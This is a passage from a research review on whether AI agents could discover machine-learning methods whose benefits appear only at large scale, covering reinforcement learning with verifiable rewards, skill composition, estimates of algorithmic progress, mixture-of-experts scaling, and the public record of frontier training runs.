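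Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to some of the hardest problems to check for lucky guesses. In one set of school mathematics questions, the model had answered 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current RLVR did not produce new patterns of reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning, or practice with tools over many steps, would do the same.

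Other studies report that reinforcement learning alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model learned rules for rewriting strings of symbols. The hardest test problems left too little room to apply the ordinary rules one by one. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, while the pretrained model almost never solved them in 1,024. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which describes the same kind of experiment, reports that the model combined simple rules into larger strategies although it was rewarded only for the final answer.

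*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by several of the researchers behind OMEGA, describes families of programming problems that the model never solved before training, despite many attempts. During training, it earned almost no reward for a long time, and then its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In an early experiment for *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), a chemistry model similarly began with no successes at working out how to make a molecule from simpler ones, then learned to give correct answers without first studying worked examples.

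### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how familiar the tasks were to the original model. Yue and colleagues mostly used school and competition mathematics and ordinary programming problems, which are common in pretraining data. The studies with positive results mostly used tasks on which the original model almost always failed. Zhang and colleagues reproduced both outcomes in a single model. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged on problems within the pretraining range, while it could raise pass@128 by up to 42% on problems just beyond that range. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the original model already suited the task.

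Losses can also hide gains because pass@k is a net figure. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and followed individual problems. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most of that extra training went to problems the model could already solve, and it made the model's answers less varied.

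*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the losses to problems that the original model solved only occasionally. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics tests.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight of its latest attempts, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. The model could learn from these failures because the method penalises wrong answers instead of ignoring them. The penalties push the model away from its usual mistakes, though not directly towards the right answer. They built a fuller training method on this idea, with modest results. On two of the harder tests, its pass@256 matched the original model's or beat it by 0.2 points. The largest gain was 10 points on a competition with 30 problems, or three more problems solved.

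Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter language model. When trained only on hard problems, the model steadily learned to solve more of the problems that the original model had always failed. With long training, it also forgot how to solve easier problems, and its overall pass@k fell. The forgetting outweighs the gains in mathematics, where the original model can already solve most problems, but the gains are visible on an unfamiliar task, where the model has little to forget.

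*KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved a search agent at every number of attempts tested, and that two attempts by the trained agent beat 16 by the original. The agent used GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model than any that Yue and colleagues tested, and worked over many steps with tools, as they had suggested trying. But 16 attempts may be too few to show whether the original agent would catch up, because the original models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to do so.

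Even 256 failed attempts do not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. If the chance of success is one in a thousand per attempt, all 256 attempts will fail about 77% of the time. Whether a later success looks like a new ability or a more reliable old one therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers made. For a research agent, reliability can matter as much as a new ability, since developers can afford only a few large training runs.

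Some researchers have looked inside the models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes which answers a model gives without reshaping how the model represents arithmetic errors internally. Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left models much closer to their starting point than training on worked examples did. Both findings fit the view of Yue and colleagues but do not settle the dispute, since a small internal change might be enough for a model to combine two skills it already has.

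### Learning to combine skills

Recombination is the kind of novelty that matters most for much of machine-learning research, and here the experimental results conflict more sharply. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning teaches models new skills by composing old ones. In their experiments, a model trained this way to combine skills on one task could also combine skills on another, provided it already had the separate skills the second task required. They did not see this transfer when they trained on the same data by next-token prediction.

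OMEGA seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' result, but the two studies rewarded different things. Sun and colleagues trained their model only on separate skills, while Yuan and colleagues rewarded theirs for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares the two approaches. Training on combined tasks improved performance on both those tasks and the separate skills, but training on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks. Developers should therefore train research agents on whole projects, such as those *ML-AutoResearch* generates, as well as on isolated exercises in coding or statistics.

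That does not explain the results of *Select and Improve* (2026), which rewarded models for solving chains of algebra problems. Models previously trained on worked examples of two-part chains learned to solve chains of three to five parts. Models trained on the separate steps but not on chains did not improve. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that the starting models differed in how many examples of combined steps their other training data contained, since ordinary computer code is full of functions that use the results of other functions.

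*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also shows that a few worked combinations can help a lot. On problems that apply four string operations in a row, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A warm-up on worked combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half the training budget.

Longer problems can look like new combinations when they only repeat a known pattern. Park, Kaur and Arora (*How does RL induce skill composition?*) tell the two apart using a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They record the structure of each solution as well as its length, and find that models generalise to games with more numbers.

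### Where learning starts, and how far it can go

If a model never succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives it nothing to learn from. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on finding a route through a network of points. Neither the original model nor any of the four trained models found a correct route, although two of the four trained about five times longer than the other two. On a smaller network, where the original model succeeded about 20% of the time, all the methods worked.

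*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tries to locate the threshold between these outcomes. In a small artificial game, a model learned a new type of action and applied it under different rules when enough groups of attempts contained a success that used the action. With fewer such groups, training reinforced what the model already did. The researchers could estimate the required number before training, but their formula failed for lower learning rates and other model sizes. They have not yet tested it on a model with ordinary pretraining.

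Zhang and colleagues suggest testing a model repeatedly during training and choosing new problems at the edge of its ability, so that tasks once out of reach become useful practice. Their results give this some support, since practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations also helped with problems of 15 to 20. In OMEGA, however, the model scored 3% on greatest common divisor problems at the fifth level of difficulty, and practice on all four lower levels left that score unchanged.

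## Measurements of methods that pay off only at large scale

In most of those controlled experiments, a program could check an answer in seconds. Claim 3 concerns methods that nobody can check so quickly, because their benefit supposedly appears only in very large training runs. Several famous methods help far more at large scale, but the most valuable of them was already well ahead in small runs. Whether such methods are hard to find depends on what researchers can learn from small runs.

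### A gain that changes with compute

No single number can express the compute-equivalent gain of a scale-dependent method, so the gain has to be a function of compute, f(C). If a training run with the old method uses C FLOP, the new method reaches the same performance with

C / f(C).

A gain of 4 means that the new method needs a quarter of the compute. A gain of 0.5 means that it needs twice as much, so at that scale it is worse than the old one. Take an invented method with

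f(C) = 0.5 × (C / 10¹⁷)^0.3.

| Compute used with the old method (FLOP) | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 4.0 |
| 10²² | 16 |
| 10²⁵ | 126 |

A modern chip performs 10¹⁷ operations in minutes. A researcher who tested the method only at that scale would find that it needs twice as much compute as the old one, drop it, and miss a 126-fold reduction in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP.

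Several small tests would give a different impression, because the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Runs at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP would show gains of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the trend would be clear even though the new method had not won a single comparison. The gain at large scale is much harder to estimate from the same runs. If the researcher started from the result at 10¹⁷ FLOP and misjudged the exponent as 0.2, the predicted gain at 10²⁵ FLOP would be 20. With an exponent of 0.4, it would be about 790. Small runs can therefore show that a method is worth testing at larger scale long before they can show how much it will save.

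### Where past gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the methods that made AI training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. An earlier statistical estimate had put the improvement at about 22,000 times.

The first experiments were ablations, which change one component of a model back to an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. The test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, to an earlier position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for the modern optimizer AdamW compared with a much older one, 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word positions, and 1.17 for a newer activation function. The choice of learning-rate schedule, including the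 cosine schedule, made a difference of less than 5%.

These gains multiply to 21.7 when combined with the gain from switching from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory) to the Transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that parts of a modern model depend on one another, so an old part does more harm when put back into a modern model than it did in its original setting. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car.

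Next they trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could get below on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how the Transformer's gain grows:

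f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28.

This is close to the exponent in the invented example, but here the Transformer started well ahead. Its gain was 7.9 at the loss the small ablation models could reach, and 29 at a lower loss that took more compute. Extending the curves gives about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels, which the researchers put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A Transformer with its newer components removed had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so those components made little difference to how the model scaled.

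The other large gain came from a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most extra compute for a bigger model. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the later rule was correct and calculated how much compute the earlier one would waste. At 2023 compute levels, switching to the later rule gave a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency.

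All the scale-independent changes together came to about 2.6, so the total is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400,

or 3,360 before rounding. Because gains multiply, the researchers measured each method's share on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes account for (log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360, which is 88%.

This is the best evidence for the first part of claim 3, and it also shows how a few discoveries can look like a steady flow. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so the lead of modern Transformers over the LSTM keeps widening even if nobody improves either design. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this lead grows 63% a year for Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. Measured against ordinary Transformers instead, the same models show a constant twofold gain. On this account, eleven years of research produced only two discoveries of the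 most valuable kind, which would give a model very few examples to learn from.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Nobody trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP to check the figure of 352. The fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ FLOP and come from networks with at most 29 million parameters, whereas DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, criticised an earlier version of the study for "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude, and added that the strength of scale dependence might change with scale.

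A small error in the exponents greatly changes the estimated gain when it is extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The estimated total gain, originally 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in every case, so the study is better evidence about which methods mattered most than about how much they saved.

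Unequal tuning may also skew the comparison, because the field spent years learning how to scale Transformers and made no comparable effort for the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or even change the scaling exponent.

Part of the measured progress may have come from better data, which they did not test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model recipes since GPT-2 with improvements in training text, from web pages linked on Reddit in 2019 to the much larger and more carefully filtered collections of 2025. They attribute most of the progress to the text, though they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent methods were both important. It notes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute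 grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods. If data accounts for much of the progress, fewer of the valuable discoveries need to have been of the kind in claim 3, although the benefit of better data may also vary with scale.

The study's final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips of a type introduced in 2017, which is a problem for sceptics who rely on it. If the extrapolation is sound, very small runs were enough to show that the Transformer's lead widens with scale, and if not, there is less reason to believe that the lead became so large. Sceptics can fairly reply that the researchers knew in advance which design to test.

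### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues counted this design as a constant twofold gain, a figure they took from earlier literature.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) fitted a formula in which the benefit of adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model shrinks as the model grows, though it predicted that some benefit would remain beyond 900 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues concluded instead that the advantage over standard dense models grows with scale. The 2022 study had kept the experts at a standard size and trained all its models on the same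 amount of text, which was too little for the larger ones. Krajewski and colleagues varied both expert size and the amount of text in more than 100 training runs, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They estimate that a dense model would need 20 times as much compute to match the best mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, and more than 40 times as much beyond 10²⁵ FLOP.

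Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found a smaller efficiency gain that also grows with compute, exceeding 7x at 10²² FLOP. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the same Ling series, reports the same trend between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. However, a theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), concludes that in some conditions extra experts mainly multiply efficiency by a constant, without changing the scaling exponent.

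The experimental estimates vary widely in size but all point in the same direction. Forethought therefore suspects that Gundlach and colleagues, who treated this method's benefit as constant across scales, understate the importance of scale-dependent methods.

A gain that grows with scale can still be visible at smaller scales. In Krajewski and colleagues' estimate, the gain only doubles while compute grows 100,000-fold, an exponent of about 0.06. Anyone who tested a good version of the design at 10²⁰ FLOP would already have seen a twentyfold saving in compute.

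### Reinforcement learning

Nobody has published a clean function relating the compute spent on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to the resulting gain in performance. Forethought gives two reasons why this relationship is hard to measure. RLVR comes last in training, after many decisions about data and pretraining that also affect the result. Its main value may also be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

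Forethought still thinks it likely that RLVR depends strongly on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes. Beren Millidge similarly argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward without it. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason this way would probably have been a waste of time. A method like this has a threshold, and tests below it would show no benefit and no trend to extrapolate.

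Above the threshold, the evidence is better. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time comparing training recipes, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They described each recipe by the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

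Two hypothetical recipes show why a short test can mislead. Both start from zero with B = 1. The quick recipe has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of it after 1,000 chip-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 60% and takes 3,000 chip-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 chip-hours, the quick recipe leads 25% to 15%. They are tied at 9,000, and by 100,000 the slow recipe leads about 58% to 50%.

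Khatri and colleagues found this pattern in real recipes, some of which looked better with little compute but were worse with a lot. Many popular adjustments changed only how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, but others moved the ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Their own recipe, ScaleRL, combines only existing techniques, and it beat the established recipes they compared it with.

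Model size also matters. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that, in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

### How much compute past discoveries took

The strongest version of claim 3 is that researchers could not have found the best methods without large runs. Josephson (2025) argued for something close to this in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article in Epoch AI's newsletter. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago had divided past advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help both small and large models, while compute-dependent advances give little or no benefit until the model uses a lot of compute. Josephson placed the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models in the compute-dependent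 group, and estimated that this group accounted for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

The team also ran experiments on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which they classed as compute-dependent, gave no gain in training.

Critics objected that these experiments do not show compute dependence. Multi-query attention was the only method tested that the team classed as compute-dependent. It is meant to save memory when a trained model generates text, but the team did not measure that saving, and its benefit in a large model is easy to calculate in advance. The experiments also used a single model size, so they could not show how any gain changes with scale. They confirm only that some methods already help in a small model. The claim that others depend on compute rests on the team's reading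 of earlier papers.

By Josephson's definition, a method is compute-independent if its benefit appears in small models and accelerates with scale. Gundlach and colleagues later measured this pattern for the Transformer. Much of the 99% figure's force comes from treating methods that help more at scale as if they helped only at scale.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at the cost of discovery more directly. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments of each original paper. These entries from Barnett's catalogue show the range:

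| Innovation | Year | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla's rule for model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction, a different training objective | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

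The Transformer is the most valuable method in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, and it is among the methods here that took the least compute to develop. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 2.5 million times as much compute as all the experiments in the Transformer paper together. Chinchilla's rule took over 2,000 times as much compute as the Transformer, which is unsurprising because the study was about how to train large models.

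A researcher limited to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019 could have made about half of the 36 innovations. A quarter needed almost no training compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and can be checked without training a model. Testing some of those still took thousands of chips for a short time.

However, among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, still 10 to 100 times less than the largest training runs used in 2025.

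Barnett gives several reasons the catalogue may understate the compute needed. It leaves out failed experiments, work that companies chose not to publish and, for most methods, later work that confirmed the benefit at scale. But the figures record the compute researchers used, and they might have managed with less. Large single advances may also be the easiest to notice in small runs, in which case the Transformer is a poor guide to the smaller improvements that companies now keep secret.

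### From large benefits to difficult discoveries

A scale-dependent method is hard to find only if small runs give no useful sign of it, and it is harder for AI to find than for people only if human researchers have some better way of finding it. A rising f(C) does not show that either condition holds.

The invented method illustrates Forethought's argument that, as compute grows, even a badly built version of a good idea stands out. If a badly built version wastes nine-tenths of its compute, its gain falls from 4 to 0.4 at 10²⁰ FLOP, where it looks like a failure, and from 126 to 12.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the improvement is still obvious. This version breaks even, with a gain of 1, at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a developer whose ordinary experiments are larger than that needs much less skill to recognise the idea.

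This reply to the sceptics would be much weaker if total compute stopped growing. Forethought considers the consequences for future progress uncertain, because progress at fixed compute may have been slower than people thought, but each new level of compute may also let researchers find methods that nobody could have found before.

Another reply is that researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones. Josephson reports this objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development. Davidson adds that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. This is a good argument that compute matters, but it also implies that these companies can pick out promising methods without a frontier training run each time.

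Such predictions have worked well in several cases. Tian and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They predicted that at 10²² FLOP, about 30 times the compute of their largest fitted run, a mixture-of-experts design would need less than a seventh of the compute of an ordinary model to perform equally well. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters for each token and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens, and the mixture-of-experts model did slightly better. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, although it was extrapolating one training recipe rather than choosing between rival methods.

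In reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. The prediction therefore extended only to twice the compute used for the fit. They also found that predictions worked for stable recipes, while some design choices broke down beyond about 4,000 hours. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested similar curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and found that the curves' reliability varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

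Predictions from small runs have also failed. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule was one such prediction, and developers who followed it would have trained models that were too large on too little text. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the advantage of Chinchilla's rule falls from about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 1.0 at 10¹⁹, then climbs to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². A researcher who extrapolated from the smaller runs would have concluded that the choice of rule was ceasing to matter. The 2022 prediction that mixture-of-experts models would lose their advantage was wrong in a similar way.

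Other methods help only at small scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing low-quality text helps a small run but can hurt a large enough one. The best settings for a successful design can also change with scale. Tian and colleagues found that the ideal proportion of experts that every token uses was about 17% in smaller runs and 8% in larger ones.

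Some of these mistakes were corrected without larger runs. Krajewski and colleagues overturned the 2022 prediction with models of under 4 billion parameters, by varying two things the earlier study had held fixed. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' error partly to their models' small size, but also to not counting some parameters and to an unsuitable learning-rate setting. Much of the skill in predicting large runs is therefore in designing and interpreting small ones. Researchers need to tune both methods at every size, vary the right quantities, and be suspicious of long extrapolations. Published papers describe these practices in detail, so the practices are not far from the training data, even if companies keep their largest tests secret. An agent may still apply them badly, as people have.

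Methods that work only above a certain scale are the hardest case, because small runs show neither a benefit nor a trend. Human researchers haven't solved this problem either. The idea of rewarding a language model for correct answers was available long before models were good enough to benefit from it. Like human researchers, an agent could retest old ideas on each new model if its developer were willing to pay for the runs.

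## What the written record holds about frontier training, and what could fill the gaps

Few developers can pay for the largest training runs, and fewer publish what happened in them. A language model can learn about these runs only from what people wrote down and made available, so claim 3 depends partly on how much of this material exists. The public record is thin for the largest runs and much better for runs one step smaller. At every scale, it describes what researchers did far more often than why they did it.

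### Known runs above 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI maintains a list of models whose training took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about half its estimate for GPT-4. In mid-2025 the list held 33 models, with compute estimates that Epoch AI rated high-precision for nine, low-precision for 14 and speculative for 10. For several models it had to infer the compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Another 22 models might have passed the threshold. In Epoch AI's broader database of over 3,500 models, even an estimate labeled "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three. Outsiders are therefore unsure of even a fact as basic as the size of most frontier runs.

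The list has presumably grown since mid-2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. That is still very few compared with the number of papers. Times Higher Education reported in November 2026 that the preprint server arXiv had received 42,152 submissions in October, or nearly 1,300 for each model on the mid-2025 list.

The comparison exaggerates the shortage. Submissions to arXiv also cover physics, mathematics and other fields, and a training run is much more than a single example, because it produces months of logs and researchers have written a great many papers about released models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. But most of those papers study the finished model, so there is much less text for a language model to learn from about how to train large models than about how they behave.

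### What the fullest accounts contain

Most of the detailed public accounts describe runs below Epoch AI's threshold. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, together with its engineers' logbook. Training used roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold. Susan Zhang and colleagues report in the accompanying paper that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When training became unstable, the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and lowered the learning rate. The logbook records faults, guesses about their causes and attempted repairs, often day by day. An agent in charge of a large run would need this kind of knowledge. BigScience, an international research collaboration, kept a similar public logbook for its model BLOOM in the same year.

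The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes unusually thorough technical reports. Its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 covers the model's design, the division of work among chips, the number formats and the learning-rate schedule. It also compares some design choices in smaller models. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours in total, most of them in the main run, but that total excludes the earlier research and experiments that led to the design. According to the report, the run had no irrecoverable jumps in loss and never had to be restarted from an earlier checkpoint, so readers can learn little from it about rescuing a failing run. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 does include a section on unsuccessful attempts, but the section is only a few paragraphs long.

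Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, is an exception among the largest models because Meta's report on it describes the data, the scaling experiments and the hardware problems at length. In one 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unplanned.

Fully open projects provide much more detail on smaller runs. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with their training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs, so other researchers can repeat parts of the work. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model from 2025 used about 10²⁴ FLOP. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, also publishes plans for its experiments before running them and keeps the failures public. Its researchers report that during a 32-billion-parameter run they saw sudden jumps in loss, tried fixes that did not work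 and changed the model's design partway through.

### Why evidence is missing

Some evidence is missing because nobody ran the experiment, so opening every company's archive would not supply it. A developer with enough compute for one very large run has to settle on one set of choices, and it never learns how the alternatives would have done. For example, nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP.

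Other evidence exists but is secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method from its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. Companies also keep private the logs of frontier training runs and the smaller experiments that preceded them. Some of their methods later become public through papers and open models, but outsiders cannot tell what share stays secret without the private records.

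Researchers also leave some failures and decisions unrecorded. A researcher may glance at a training curve and drop an idea, or choose between two settings because one caused trouble years ago, in which case the log shows the setting but not the reason. Companies' internal records have this gap too, although messages and code comments preserve some of the reasoning.

### Papers gather around successful approaches

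A model that learns from papers also reflects the field's choice of subjects. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined about 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly authors used them with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all use. The coefficient was flat until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same period. Authors moved from one branch of computer science to another more than 900,000 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI.

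Lu and colleagues argue that a field that converges on its most successful approach uses up the variety from which the next breakthrough would come. Their evidence is stronger for convergence than for this loss of variety. They measure ideas by counting nouns that appear in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, so a product name can count as a new idea, while a new combination of old terms may not. They also say the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim about language models. The rise in the Gini coefficient might come largely from researchers moving into AI, even if work within AI stayed as varied as before. By their own count, AI gained more new ideas and lost fewer than other fields.

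Because the literature clusters around Transformers, it gives research agents good coverage of small improvements to today's models but worse coverage of designs that might replace the Transformer. Lu and colleagues did not measure how many failed methods go unpublished, but authors have little reason to write papers about ideas that did not work, and conferences have little reason to accept them.

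### Private archives

A company can train its models on its own code, logs and internal discussions. The logs would cover its secret runs, and the discussions would supply some of the reasoning that papers leave out. No company has published a test of whether such training makes a model better at research, so its value can only be inferred.

The closest public evidence is *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and several universities. They ran 2,653 experiments in nine settings that covered pretraining, post-training and running finished models. Each record describes the setting, the change they tried and the resulting gain or loss. They then asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes that were not in the records, and scored its predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted ranking matches the real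 one and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

Records from the same setting raised the average correlation across five settings from 0.51, with no records, to 0.77. Records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a test on five pretraining settings, even though the researchers had removed the tested changes and close copies of them from those records. The better predictions also led the model to choose better experiments. When it picked 3 out of 16, records from the same setting reduced the gain it missed by 58% on average, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%.

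In this experiment, access to records mattered more than the choice of model. On one pretraining setting, 13 language models scored between −0.36 and 0.62 without records and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved its score only from 0.61 to 0.65. If the same holds at the frontier, an outsider with an equally capable model would choose worse experiments than a company with a large archive. Wang, Liu and colleagues mention this risk. They also recommend keeping records of experiments that brought no improvement, some of which might otherwise be lost.

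The researchers put the records in the model's prompt instead of training the model on them. The experiment is therefore direct evidence for another remedy, letting an agent read documents while it works. An agent inside a company could consult secret records this way without new training. It would first have to find the right ones, since a large company's archive would not fit in even a million-token prompt like the one in this experiment.

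### Past methods and the next ones

A model with access to a company's archive might learn the company's past methods without getting better at finding new ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues' results are partial evidence against this, because the changes the model ranked were absent from the records and included new architectures and training objectives as well as adjusted settings. But the model was choosing from a list of candidates, so the experiment did not test whether the records would help it think of better ones.

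Past experiments can also mislead. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the optimizer Muon would improve the result by 0.018, because similar changes had helped in other settings. But the new setting already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5 predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035, without seeing any records of past experiments. Its general knowledge of training was more useful there than a list of similar cases.

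Archives also contain far more routine experiments than major discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of eleven years of progress to two scale-dependent methods. Even if each leading company has secretly found several more, its archive holds only a handful of examples of such discoveries. That would be a serious limit if a model had to learn discovery from whole examples. It would matter less if the skill consists mostly of smaller habits, such as testing at several sizes and distrusting comparisons where only one method was well tuned, because an archive would have thousands of examples of those. Nobody has published an experiment that tests which is true.

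### Research tasks made to order

Developers can also supply missing data by creating research tasks and letting agents work on them. The record of an agent's work includes its failed attempts and many of the decisions that papers leave out. But developers can only collect these records for tasks that fit their budget for practice.

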